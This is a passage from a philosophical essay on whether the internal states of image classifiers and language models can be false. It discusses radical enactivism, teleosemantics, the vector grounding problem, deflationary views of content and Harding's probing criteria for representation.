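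The radical enactivist view looks attractive for the classifier because the functional account could not settle whether h is supposed to correspond to horses, to whatever annotators call horses, or to a horse-like outline. But part of the problem remains, because when the cow appears, h has missed if its target is a horse but not if its target is a horse-like outline. A history that leaves open which states are false seems to leave equally open which responses are misses. Hutto and Myin could reply that the animal's success settles the matter, since a frog with a lead pellet in its stomach has not eaten. The classifier's success depends on matching the annotator's label, but that label is compared with the output, not with h.

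The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. Without it, the other premises show at most that nobody has yet explained how natural states get content, and, as Steiner points out, natural states may have content even if nobody has explained how. Hutto and Myin hold the premise because, in teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on its history. That history may explain why frogs have the mechanism that moves the tongue, but it is not part of the mechanism. The same reasoning applies to networks. The classifier that a random number generator produced by accident has the same weights as the trained classifier, so it labels the same cow a horse by the same steps. If h is false in only one of the two networks, its falsity cannot be what produces the label.

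Shea and others can reply that content is supposed to explain why the tongue movement or the label was a failure, not why it occurred. So premise 4 depends on whether explaining a failure requires appealing to false states. The neuroscientist Eric Thomson pressed this question in a comment on a blog post in which Hutto and Myin presented their book.

### The songbird's template

Thomson's example was birdsong. A fledgling spends time near an adult that sings a particular song, then may go months without singing. When it starts, it sings badly, as a baby babbles, but it listens to itself and its song slowly comes to match the adult's. If it goes deaf before it has learned, it never produces the right song.

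Neuroscientists explain this by saying that the young bird stores a template of the adult's song. Its brain compares each attempt with the template, and the difference drives learning. Thomson asked how anyone could give this explanation without appealing to content. The memory is of one specific song, and he compared it to a map of New York City, which can be more or less accurate.

Myin replied that the explanation needs no content. Hearing the adult changes the structure of the young bird's brain, and those changes affect how it later learns to sing. The changes correspond systematically to the adult's song, and this correspondence is enough to explain the result. He called this "specificity without specification", a phrase he credits to Ludger van Dijk. In his view, describing changes in the connections between neurons as stored information adds nothing to the explanation.

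Thomson answered that systematic covariation *is* information, so Myin was already relying on the information he claimed to do without. Thomson granted that covariation alone isn't enough for representation, because otherwise a tree's shadow would represent the time. But he thought it was enough if the bird's inner map also has a function and helps control what the bird does.

The two sides agree on nearly all the facts. Thomson cited neurons that respond to a recording of the adult's song when the young bird is silent, and experiments in which preventing the connections between neurons from changing during the learning period disrupted learning. Myin did not dispute either finding. The evidence shows that something specific to one song persists in the brain and guides later learning, which is consistent with both descriptions.

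The example also gives Thomson less support than it first seems to. The bird adjusts its song to fit the template rather than the reverse, so the template is like the setting on a thermostat. If a man wants his house at 20 degrees but accidentally sets the dial to 19, the house will be too cold, but the setting is not false. Similarly, a template that differs from the adult's song will lead the young bird to sing the wrong song. We can call the template an inaccurate memory, but we can also call it a bad copy, and a copy of a gene can be bad without being false.

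Thomson's other example, from tests of working memory, is harder to redescribe. A subject sees a red square, which disappears, and must press the correct button after a delay. In some versions the subject learns which button goes with which colour only after the delay, so the brain has to keep something specific to red rather than just prepare a movement. If it keeps something specific to green instead, the subject presses the wrong button. It is natural to say that the brain has the colour wrong, because the stored state stands in for something the subject can no longer see and the right response is not yet fixed. A radical enactivist can still say that the brain is in the state that green squares usually leave behind. That is accurate, but it explains the error only if we add that the square was red and that the later response depends on a match with its colour. With those additions, the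 explanation includes most of what people mean by an inaccurate memory.

### A misfiring network state without truth conditions

Hutto and Myin state their view for living things, but it might be extended to a trained image classifier as follows. Training strengthened the link from h to "horse" because the link led to the right label when horses were present, and the network thereby became sensitive to horses. One night a cow makes h high, the later layers respond as they do to horses, and the network outputs "horse". Responses of this kind used to succeed because horses were there, so this one fails because there is no horse.

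This account describes the same events as the functional one and gives as much detail about their causes. It omits only the claim that h was false. If someone lowers h by hand and the label changes to "cow", both accounts can explain why. Whether such corrections favour one account is a separate question.

The radical enactivist view extends easily to neural networks in one respect. Hutto and Myin discuss Rosa Cao's claim that a single neuron, if it represented anything, would represent little more than "I'm active!", because it responds only to what happens next to it. They agree with her that evolution coordinates such local responses with the wider world, so long as "evolution" includes individual development and learning. They then apply her conclusion about single neurons to all brain activity. A number in a classifier's third layer is much like the neuron, since it depends only on the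 numbers in the second.

Radical enactivists also warn against treating information as a commodity that brains pick up, store and move around. This warning needs adjusting for a network, because an engineer can save h to a disk and copy it to another machine. But she is copying a number, and it takes a further argument to show that this also copies a claim about horses.

Extending the view to a classifier is difficult in another respect, because contentless targeting belongs to living, adaptive agents, and a classifier has no needs and seeks nothing. A strict radical enactivist might therefore deny that it targets horses. Its mistakes would then be failures only for the people who use it, as a toaster's are. A more lenient enactivist could say that training is a form of learning and that learning is enough for targeting. h is never false on either version, but the classifier can miss a horse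 only on the lenient one.

Other authors have come close to applying the view to machines. Neumann (2026), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, draws on radical enactivism to argue that behaviour-based robots do not need to represent the world, whereas human beings do. These robots are not trained classifiers, however. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks whether large language models ever began to represent anything. Wu describes a network's activations as statistical encodings, which compress regularities in the training data, and leaves open whether training also produces states that can misrepresent. Wu does not adopt the enactivist answer, and holds that enactivism, like teleosemantics, relies at some point on concepts that already assume a system organised to represent.

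Someone who denies that h has content could still call it a representation. Steiner criticises Hutto and Myin for assuming that whatever represents must have content. Noam Chomsky, for example, uses "mental representation" for states that play a part in mental computation and finds no use there for "content" or "reference". Engineers use "representation" for activations in much the same way, so a radical enactivist about networks could accept their usage and object only when someone infers that an activation is false.

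### Headlights that come on too dim

Mann and Pain think the argument against teleosemantics conflates two requirements. The first is that a state with content must be capable of being true or false. The second is that it must represent its object under some description, as when a person thinks of the same man as a novelist on one occasion and as a neighbour on another. They argue that teleosemantics meets the first requirement and does not have to meet the second.

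They introduce the first point with a car whose headlights adjust themselves. A sensor tracks the light around the car and sends a signal that sets the brightness of the headlights. Suppose light levels run from 0 to 100, the signal is supposed to be a tenth of the light level, and the brightness is 10 minus the signal. At dusk the light level is 30, so the signal is 3, the brightness is 7, and the driver can see the road. Now suppose a shop window shines straight at the sensor while the road ahead is still at 30. The signal is 8 and the brightness is only 2. The headlights have responded correctly to the signal, but the driver can't see. The fault is in the signal, which is 5 higher than it should be.

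Hutto and Myin accept that such signals have functions and that their correspondence with light levels explains why the headlights work. Mann and Pain reply that the critics are thinking of a correlation, when the relevant correspondence is a mapping rule. A correlation is a statistical fact about how signals and light levels have occurred together, whatever the cause. A mapping rule is a correspondence that the signal is *supposed* to have, and it is determined by how the sensor and the headlights are built to work together. If shop windows dazzled the sensor every evening, the correlation would change but the mapping rule would stay the same, because the headlights would still need a signal of 3 when the light level was 30.

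This gives Mann and Pain an answer to the second premise. They agree that covariation is not content, and that adding a function to covariation might not produce content either. But on a theory like Millikan's, functions create the mapping rule, and a signal's truth condition is the state of affairs that the rule assigns to it. Tree rings, like smoke, have no such rule and so cannot be false. The theory also allows a signal to be correct even though it came about in the wrong way, as when a short circuit happens to produce a signal of 3 while the light level is 30.

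Philosophers disagree about whether such mappings make a signal true or false, or only matched or mismatched to the world. Michael Rescorla has argued that anyone who thinks the mappings amount to truth conditions must show that they do. Mann and Pain reply that neither he nor the other critics say what the mappings lack, apart from representation under a description. They also worry that the dispute is only about words. Millikan agrees with Hutto and Myin about the frog's eyes, its tongue and the history that links them, and differs from them only over whether to call the signal true or false.

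The dispute is not entirely verbal, because the headlights' signal could be either a report that the light level is 80 or an instruction to dim the headlights to 2, and an instruction can be unsuitable but not false. When only one device uses a signal, and always in the same way, it is hard to see what would make the signal a report. The case for calling it accurate or inaccurate seems stronger when several devices use it for different purposes. Suppose it also sets the brightness of the dashboard and controls whether a sunshade is lowered. If all three go wrong at once, the simplest explanation is that the signal misrepresents the light level, since the three instructions have little else in common. A horse classifier that only outputs labels would then be a weak case for false internal states, and a network that used h to caption pictures, count animals and answer questions about them would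 be a better one.

The second demand concerns a puzzle that Mann and Pain illustrate with a man called Fred. Fred reads that Mark Twain has died and is mildly interested. Later a grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved local character, has died, and Fred is upset. Twain and Clemens are the same man, so the two beliefs have the same truth condition, yet they affect Fred differently. Many philosophers conclude that content must include the way a person thinks of a thing as well as the thing itself. If so, a theory that supplies only truth conditions is incomplete.

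Millikan argues that Fred has two mental concepts of one man. The grocer's news activates one, and the newspaper activated the other. The concepts connect to different memories and feelings, which explains why Fred reacts differently even though his two beliefs have the same content. If she is right, a state can be true or false without representing anything under a description, and Hutto and Myin's third premise no longer counts against the frog's signal. They could still rely on the second premise. Steiner notes that they also target more modest theories, on which content requires only conditions of accuracy. So Mann and Pain's treatment of the headlights matters more to the dispute about networks than their treatment of Fred.

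### Learning without labels

Hutto and Myin object to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. They argue that the brain would need contents before it could guess what is out there, so it could not have got those contents by guessing. They call this problem "bootstrap hell". In *Unsupervised learning and the natural origins of content*, Tomasz Korbak (2019) replies that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, can produce representations with content. His examples include neural language models, which start with random weights and learn by predicting words, without anyone supplying the words' meanings.

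He also draws on Brian Skyrms's models of how signals acquire meaning. In a simple version, one player sees whether it is raining and shows a red or a green card. The other sees only the card and takes an umbrella or a sunhat. If the choice suits the weather, both receive a reward, and each becomes slightly more likely to repeat what they did. The cards mean nothing at first. If red happens to precede an umbrella on a few wet days, the habit strengthens until red regularly goes with rain. In another run, green might have gone with rain instead. Once the habit has settled, a red card on a sunny day looks very much like a false signal, although nobody agreed on what red means.

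Radical enactivists have an answer to each example. The red card could be an instruction to take an umbrella, and the headlights' signal an instruction to dim. A language model trains on text that people wrote, which by Hutto and Myin's own account gets its meaning from public practices, so the model does not start from a world without content. Korbak cites language models that are small by current standards, such as GPT-2, but this point applies equally to larger ones. A network that learned from unlabelled video would be a cleaner test, though Hutto and Myin would again distinguish its success at prediction from truth.

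Korbak's other objection is harder to answer. Hutto and Myin hold that content arose when creatures without it developed social practices of making claims. Korbak argues that this step from no content to content is equivalent to the one they say a brain cannot take. Roberts (2013), in *Radicalizing Enactivism*, a review of their first book, had already remarked that they set very high standards for other theories of content and say comparatively little about how language and shared practices provide it. Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, still treats this as a problem. If a group of contentless creatures can come to have content by correcting one another, it is not clear why a network could not come to have it through training that uses labels to correct its errors, though this doesn't show that h has content.

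### Mistakes with nothing broken

If the classifier's states are not false, we need a term other than "malfunction" for what goes wrong with the cow at night. "Malfunction" ordinarily suggests damage, such as a corrupted file, and the classifier is no more broken than the frog that snaps at a pellet.

In *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) offer an account of mistakes in living things. An organism makes a mistake when it does something that threatens its ability to act effectively in its environment. A healthy broody hen makes a mistake when she sits on a golf ball, although no part of her has malfunctioned. Hens cannot tell golf balls from eggs. Mistakes differ from what the theory calls mere failures, which happen to an organism without its doing anything, as when an avalanche crushes it. Some mistakes are unavoidable, in that the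 animal cannot learn or be trained not to make them. The hen's seems to be one of these, whereas a frog that mistimes its leap at an insect can do better next time.

If the theory were applied to the classifier, a power cut would count as a mere failure, a corrupted file as a malfunction and the cow at night as a mistake. This application is also a construction. Oderberg and colleagues define effective action by health, survival and flourishing, and a classifier has none of these. One could substitute success at its task. The accidental classifier would then, unusually, make the same mistakes as the trained one, because under this theory mistakes depend on what a thing can do now and its history has no special role, though somebody would have to set the accidental classifier's task.

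A radical enactivist could welcome a kind of error that requires neither damage nor falsehood, but Oderberg and colleagues' theory of such error may still rely on representation. They describe the hen as "taking a reading" of whether there are eggs nearby, and a reading can be inaccurate. The frog that leaps too late needs no such description. Perhaps some mistakes, like the frog's, are only misses and others are misidentifications, in which case the classifier's error looks more like the hen's.

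Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, instead distinguishes malfunction, "mindless misrepresentation" and "cognitive error". Suppose a woman comes down the twelve steps outside her house, sees only ten because of an optical illusion, and falls. If she had fallen because of arthritis, her body would have malfunctioned, but she would have misrepresented nothing. In the illusion case, her eyes and brain are working properly, but she has the number of steps wrong. Toribio calls this misrepresentation mindless because the woman is not to blame for it. Joe, a trained logician, makes a cognitive error. He knows that London is larger than Paris, learns that Paris is larger than St. Louis, and concludes that St. Louis is larger than London. His conclusion is false even if nothing he ever does depends on it. He can also be asked for his reasons, and he should have done better.

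The philosopher John Haugeland argued that, in biological terms, a system cannot work properly and still misinform. He imagined birds that have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. He saw no grounds for saying that a healthy bird that rejects a rare harmless yellow butterfly has mistaken it for a poisonous one. Toribio disagrees, because the bird behaves as if the world were as it usually has been, and this time the world is different. But Toribio also thinks that this sort of rightness and wrongness depends entirely on success in some task, such as finding food, and that biological theories cannot explain the kind of error Joe makes.

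It seems about right to classify the network's response to the cow at night as a mindless misrepresentation. The network is in working order, its response depends on what pictures have usually been like, and nobody could reasonably blame it or ask it for reasons. Hutto and Myin could accept this and object only to the word "misrepresentation". They would say that if task success is the only standard, the bird and the classifier have failed without misrepresenting anything.

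The woman who seems to see ten steps when there are twelve is a more serious problem for radical enactivists. Roberts points out that if perception attributes no properties to things, it is hard to distinguish an illusion from accurate perception, even for adult humans. Hutto and Myin allow that things can look a certain way to an animal, but they deny that this look is correct or incorrect. This is hard to believe about how the steps look to the woman, but much easier to believe about the classifier, because there is no reason to think that the cow looked any way to it at all.

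## The views that errors are relative to text or to an interpreter

Suppose somebody types "A goldfish can remember things for about" and a language model continues with "three seconds". This is a popular misconception, since goldfish can remember things for months. A defender of the functional account might say that some state of the model is false about goldfish, while a radical enactivist would say at most that the model has missed its target. Between these is the view that the state is true because it is about what people write or believe, and many people do write that goldfish have a three-second memory. Another view in between is that the state is false only relative to a description of it that we find useful.

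### Content about text and belief

The first position starts from the functional account's requirement that there be a history of selection. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that current language models have serious trouble meeting this requirement of teleosemantics.

1. A state represents whatever selection favoured it for corresponding to.
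2. Pre-training favours states that help to predict the next word, and what helps is information about which words occur together. So the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics.
3. Fine-tuning, the later stage of training, relies on text that people wrote and marks that people gave. Both express what people believe, so fine-tuning redirects the states towards human beliefs.
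4. Neither stage favours states for corresponding to the world itself.

Co-occurrence statistics are easiest to see in older systems, which Jumbly Grindrod describes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. These systems gave each word a list of numbers, and one number in the list for "dog" might record how often "dog" occurred near "bark". That number is about text, so it would be wrong if somebody had miscounted, but not if dogs had stopped barking and writers still described them as barking. A modern network does not store such counts, but it too learns only from text in pre-training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, draw a similar conclusion about belief. They think any implicit beliefs a model had would be about correlations between tokens (words or pieces of words), because developers train it throughout to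 predict tokens.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that a model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its training text and feedback, and that people can easily distort those truths. It also notes that hallucination is consistent with the view that models do not represent the world. This is weak evidence for that view, because a model that represented the world but sometimes got it wrong would also hallucinate.

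None of this makes models incompetent. The ICML paper holds that a system can understand a subject without having states directed at the world. A woman who knew exactly what experienced taxi drivers believe about London's streets, and nothing else about London, could give excellent directions. But if the drivers all wrongly believed that a certain bridge was open, she would send people to it even though her own beliefs, which are all about the drivers, were true.

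The second step is questionable because it infers what the states are about from what training rewards. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, yet nobody thinks that the frog's signal is about offspring. Similarly, a model might track facts, such as Poland's capital, as a step towards predicting text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* rejects the argument that models cannot represent the world because they are trained only to predict the next word. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* treats content about the world as a serious empirical possibility even for models that learn from text alone. The goldfish sentence is a difficult case for this reply, however, because the state that best helps the model predict it is one that tracks the misconception.

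### Training that depends on the facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some training does favour states because they correspond to the world. The vector grounding problem adapts an older problem about symbols. Someone learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese can only go from one string of characters to another, and a model that turns lists of numbers into other lists seems to be in the same position. Some researchers have proposed linking words to sensory images, to other words or to a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that such links only connect one representation to another. The model needs reference, the relation between a representation and the thing it is about.

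The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for a state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People who live in the world write the text, so the text carries information about the world. The connection is indirect, but so are many human connections. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts can still be about it because they learned of it from others, who had learned of it in turn. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model is one more link in such a chain.

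For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. An ultimate function is a broader goal that the model achieves by predicting tokens. Their main example is fine-tuning with human feedback. The raters follow explicit norms that usually include truthfulness, so their ratings depend partly on whether an answer matches the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the tuned model has the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements, and that it misrepresents when it writes something false. The model need not be accurate to have this function, just as a beaver's splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms.

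Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more speculatively, that a prompt can supply a function temporarily. If a user lists several colour names with their numerical codes in a prompt and then asks for the code for cyan, the right answer depends on the colour. The model picks up the task from the examples without changing its weights, and it loses the function when the exchange ends. In a 2026 summary of the paper, they say more tentatively that next-word prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in formally constrained domains such as board games.

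CLIP is a network that learns to match pictures with captions. Surprisingly, they deny that its states refer to anything in the world, because its training gives it no function beyond this matching. This is a little hard to reconcile with a generous view of the horse classifier, which also learned to match pictures with words that people supplied.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the whole strategy. He argues that teleosemantics earned its credibility from cases of animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, so their training history connects them to the world only through the human raters. The uranium example partly answers this objection, since people also rely on others to connect some of their words to the world. But people who have never seen uranium have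 direct experience of similar things, such as rocks. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves grant that a language model's complete dependence on human go-betweens is a substantial difference from the biological case.

### One misconception under three functions

The model that says goldfish remember things for three seconds might have the function of predicting text, of pleasing a rater or of stating the truth. To see how the first of these treats the misconception, suppose that the training text contains 100 passages with the words "A goldfish can remember things for about". In 70 of them the next words are "three seconds", in 20 they are "several months", and in 10 they are something else. For simplicity, treat each phrase as a single token. Pre-training penalises the model for each passage by

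> −ln(the probability that the model gave to the words that actually came next).

A model that gives the three continuations probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an average penalty of about 0.80. A second model gives "three seconds" only 0.1 and "several months" 0.8, as it might if its probabilities reflected the facts about fish. Its average penalty is about 1.89. Training will therefore push the second model towards the first, because "three seconds" is the right answer for predicting this text, even though it is a misconception.

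A continuation can still be wrong by this standard. If the prompt begins with the title of a journal of fish biology, "several months" may be the likelier continuation, and a model that assigns a high probability to "three seconds" has then made a mistake about text. So content about text satisfies the misrepresentation requirement, although different things count as errors.

The verdicts on the two answers, without the journal title, are as follows.

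| Candidate function | What the answer has to match | "Three seconds" | "Several months" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the text | The words that usually come next | Right | Wrong |
| Please a rater who accepts the misconception | The rater's belief | Right | Wrong |
| Please a well-informed rater | The rater's belief | Wrong | Right |
| State the truth | How long goldfish remember things | Wrong | Right |

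These judgments apply to the model's output. An inner state could differ from that output, since a model might have one state that tracks how long goldfish remember things and another that tracks what people say about goldfish.

The dispute between the ICML paper and Coelho Mollo and Millière is mainly about the last two rows, which contain the same verdicts. If the raters are well informed, a model that pleases them will earn the same rewards as a model that states the truth, so the rewards alone cannot show which function the training produced. The frog example raised the same difficulty, because the small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond were flies.

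Millikan's appeal to what the consumer needs gave the frog's signal a content about food, but it seems to give the model's state a content about what raters believe. An answer earns a reward only if the rater accepts it, whatever goldfish are like, and a rater who believes the misconception will mark "several months" down. This is a good reason to side with the ICML paper about goldfish.

This reason is weaker in other subjects, because raters do not always go by what they already believe, and training does not always use raters. Developers can reward a model when a program it has written runs and produces the right result. People still choose the tests, but believing that the program works does not make it pass them. There is then a fairly good case that a state that tracks whether the program will ever stop running is about the program. The same model's goldfish state may instead be about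 what people believe. There is no obvious reason why one answer should hold for everything a model has learned.

One could avoid the question of history by saying that a model gets its functions from the intentions of its designers and users, much as a doorbell does. If the developers wanted true answers, then "three seconds" is a failure even if every rater liked it. But the answer then fails by the developers' standard, and it is unclear why that standard should also determine what a state inside the model is about.

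Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that do not match human concepts. The state behind "three seconds" might track something we have no word for, perhaps a mixture of what people say about pets and how confidently they say it. We could then know that the state had a correctness condition without being able to say whether it was met.

### Content as a description we find useful

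On the second position, a state's content belongs to our description of it. Frances Egan defends the best-known version, for example in "A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation" (2020). She separates the scientific theory of a mechanism from a commentary on it, which she calls a gloss. The theory specifies which mathematical function the mechanism computes, meaning which output it gives for each input, and how it does so. Scientists add a gloss when they say that a state represents an edge or a face. The gloss shows how the computation contributes to something we want to explain, such as how an animal sees, and it depends on our interests and on the mechanism's usual surroundings.

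For the horse classifier, the theory proper would specify how the pixels of a photograph determine h and how h affects the label. In ordinary photographs h is high mostly when there is a horse, and people want the classifier to find horses, so "horse" is a convenient gloss. When the cow at night makes h high, h has the value that its mathematical function assigns to those pixels, so the computation contains no error and h is false only under the gloss. If a hardware fault changed a digit of h, the network would have made a mistake by the standard of the mathematical function, but mistakes of that kind are different and much rarer.

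On Rosa Cao's pragmatic view, whether to describe a system in terms of representations depends on what the description helps us explain. Applied to the classifier, this would mean that we may call h a representation of horses if doing so helps us understand how the classifier sorts photographs and which ones it will misclassify.

These views have the advantage of making it less urgent to decide what h is supposed to correspond to, a question that the functional account left open and that seems unanswerable. A deflationist can let an engineer debugging a photo library gloss h as "horse" and a researcher studying the early layers gloss it as "horse-like outline". The two need not disagree about anything in the network. Similarly, in the goldfish case, a company that sells a question-answering service will describe the model as wrong about fish, while a linguist who studies common phrases will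 describe it as right about English prose.

Views of this sort usually remain realist about vehicles, the physical or numerical states that carry the content. Mace (2025), in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, argues that this realism is less secure than it looks. To show that a pattern of brain activity is real, researchers rely on finding the same pattern in other systems, but it is unclear how to measure whether two patterns are the same. The problem is milder within a single network, where an engineer can read h exactly, but it returns when someone claims that two networks with different weights contain the same horse state.

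The main objection to the second position is that an output can be an error by our standard without being an error by the system's own. Suppose a farmer uses the classifier to look for stray horses, and her neighbour uses it to look for any large animal on the road. The cow at night makes h high and the network outputs "horse". h is then false for the farmer but true for the neighbour. The network is the same in both cases, so the falsehood seems to depend on what the farmer wanted rather than on anything about h.

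Deflationists can answer that we are not free to choose any gloss, because glossing h as "teapot" would be useless for explaining what the classifier does. That is true, but a description can be useful without giving the system a standard of its own. Thinking of a river as trying to reach the sea helps us guess which way the water will go, but a river that dries up in a desert has not made a mistake.

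If falsehood comes only from useful descriptions, the capacity for error is also a poor test for content. We could gloss the height of the mercury in a thermometer as the temperature outdoors and say that the thermometer misrepresents when it is indoors. Almost anything we can take a reading from would pass such a test. A deflationist may not mind, since Egan never offered error as a way to tell real from apparent content. But her account doesn't help anyone who hopes to learn from a network's errors whether its states are really about horses.

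In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Quentin Ruyant discusses a similar problem about scientific models and maps. If somebody uses a map of Lisbon to find his way around Brussels, we say that he is misusing a map of Lisbon, not that he has a very inaccurate map of Brussels. Ruyant concludes that a user's intentions alone cannot determine what a map represents, because misuse would then be impossible. He suggests that norms of appropriate use determine it. These norms may come from the map's makers, from institutions or from established practice, and they allow a map to represent Lisbon inaccurately.

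On his account, a language model represents a class of "appropriate" text that its developers have constructed. They filter the training text to remove duplicate paragraphs, passages with blacklisted words and writing that their software rates as low in quality, partly by comparing it with trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Fine-tuning narrows the class further. So if they meant to exclude popular misconceptions, "three seconds" might be a good prediction of what people write and still misrepresent the class the developers had in mind. This is better than letting each user decide, because the farmer and her neighbour can now be wrong about what the classifier is for, but the norms still come from other people.

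*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes a harder line, claiming that even a sophisticated world model is an artefact whose significance "depends entirely on human interpretation and uptake". One of its examples is JEPA, a design in which a network discards unpredictable detail and keeps what is relevant to the prediction at hand. The paper points out that the designers supply the objectives that determine what is relevant. This argument seems too quick, because where a standard came from does not by itself settle whether the system now has it. A child's clapping, for example, can acquire a function even though the parents decide when to smile at it.

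Wojciech Kryszak raises a better version of the worry in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary. He asks how a fine-tuned model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, such as one that keeps a machine at a set speed. People tune the controller too, and its states also help it succeed by a standard that people have set. A defender of functions could say that the controller's states do represent, though very simply, like the signal in the self-adjusting headlights. Anyone who finds that absurd needs to explain what a language model has that the controller lacks, and the model's size is not much of an explanation.

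### Sentences that are false in English

"A goldfish can remember things for about three seconds" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" are both false in English, which is clear without settling any of this. The meaning that words get from other people's minds or practices is often called derived meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, examine the idea that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on content without creating any. If somebody photocopies a newspaper article about goldfish that contains the misconception, the copy is as false as the original, but the photocopier hasn't made an error. Models also write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that even these can inherit their meaning from text that people wrote. They see more difficulty in cases where a model uses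 a new name for a new thing, because there is no earlier human use of the name to inherit a reference from. These cases would make sense if models had beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. The goldfish sentence doesn't raise this difficulty, since all its words are old.

Marks do not inherit a sentence's meaning just by looking like the sentence. If an ant crawling over a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", most philosophers would say that it has not used the sentence. The question is whether the same is true of a language model that outputs those words.

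Grindrod distinguishes theories of how mental states have meaning from theories of how pieces of language do, and argues that we should judge a model's output by the latter. He doubts that models meet the conditions for mental content, including those that Coelho Mollo and Millière defend. But language is distinctive in that its speakers depend on a system that already exists, so a model might use words meaningfully without having mental content.

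Grindrod uses two theories to argue that a language model without beliefs or intentions could still use words meaningfully in its own right, and not only with derived meaning. Gareth Evans divided the people who use a name into producers, who know its bearer and keep the practice of using the name going, and consumers, who pick the name up from them. Someone who has read about a long-dead sailor in one book can use his name to refer to him, although she adds nothing to the practice. On this theory, a language model can be a consumer but not a producer. On Millikan's theory, speakers keep reproducing a word because its earlier uses did something for speakers and hearers, and the word gets its meaning from that history. A model's words belong to the same history, unlike marks that an ant happens to leave in sand.

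Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) defend a related view about reference. They argue that a word refers because of its history, not because the speaker has had any particular experience of what it refers to. The histories of the words in a model's input may therefore be enough for the words in its output to refer, even if the model has no access to those histories.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that model outputs are meaningless because literal meaning requires intentions and models lack intentions of the right kind. In one of their examples, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat and thinks she means that, but most people would judge that what she said was false. So her intention seems to decide what "bat" means here, even though her listeners interpret it differently.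 If a model printed the same sentence, no intention would decide between the two meanings. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a 130-centimetre five-year-old compared with other five-year-olds but not compared with adults, and something has to settle which comparison is meant.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this affects all sentences, not only ambiguous or incomplete ones, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about a car, and they hold that the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. They accept that readers can gain true beliefs from a model's outputs, and presumably readers can gain false ones in the same way. On their view, the goldfish sentence is strictly neither true nor false as the model produced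 it, and the falsehood first appears when somebody reads it and believes it. The output would then mislead the reader much as the smoke misled the walker in the wood.

The argument is strong for the bat but much weaker for the goldfish. Sita's intention can override what everybody else takes her to mean because she has one. The absence of any intention about a particular sentence does not show that the conventions of English don't determine its meaning. A display at a railway station may announce automatically that the 9.15 to Leeds is cancelled. Nobody chose that sentence, but passengers who then watch the 9.15 leave will say that the display was wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that engineers intended the display to make announcements of that type, but developers also intend chatbots to answer in the user's language. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss "tall", they also set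 aside cases in which a model's output is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. The goldfish sentence looks like one of them, since it begins with words that a person typed.

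## Testing for misrepresentation by correcting an internal state

A researcher can't read an activation the way people read a sentence, but can change it and observe the effect. If a false internal state caused a network's mistake, making that state true and changing nothing else should remove the mistake. If it does, calling the state false seems to explain more than saying "the network failed", because it identifies which state was wrong and what it was wrong about. Radical enactivists think the explanation can do without the word "false", so whether the result supports using it depends largely on what exactly the experiment changes and who decides what is true.

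Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes in detail an experiment that tests for misrepresentation by correcting an internal state, but few others have tried this. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* begins with the complaint that most interpretability work does not handle misrepresentation at all.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

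Harding divides a network in two at some layer. The earlier layers turn an input s, such as a sentence, into an activation h(s), and the later layers turn h(s) into an output. She suggests that if the activations at that layer meet three criteria, they represent a property of the inputs, such as whether a certain word is a noun or a verb.

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
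2. Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property for some input.

She intends these as building blocks that different theories can share, including Millikan's and Neander's. A task, in her sense, is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, both chosen by the researcher.

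To test for information, the researcher trains a probe, g, which takes h(s) and assigns a probability to each possible label. The true distribution, p(s), usually assigns all the probability to one label, since "waltzes" in a given sentence is either a noun or not. If the probe's average error on new inputs is low enough, the activations meet the first criterion.

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, the researcher removes it and sees whether the output gets worse. Harding gives an example, suggested by a referee, of how worse output can fail to show use. A network has to continue "The man with the children", and it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it was using the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should leave it with about 50% for each. Suppose that it moves instead to 99% "was" and 1% "were". The output may well be worse,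 but the change has nothing to do with singular and plural, so it would be no evidence that the network was using information about number.

### The correction test

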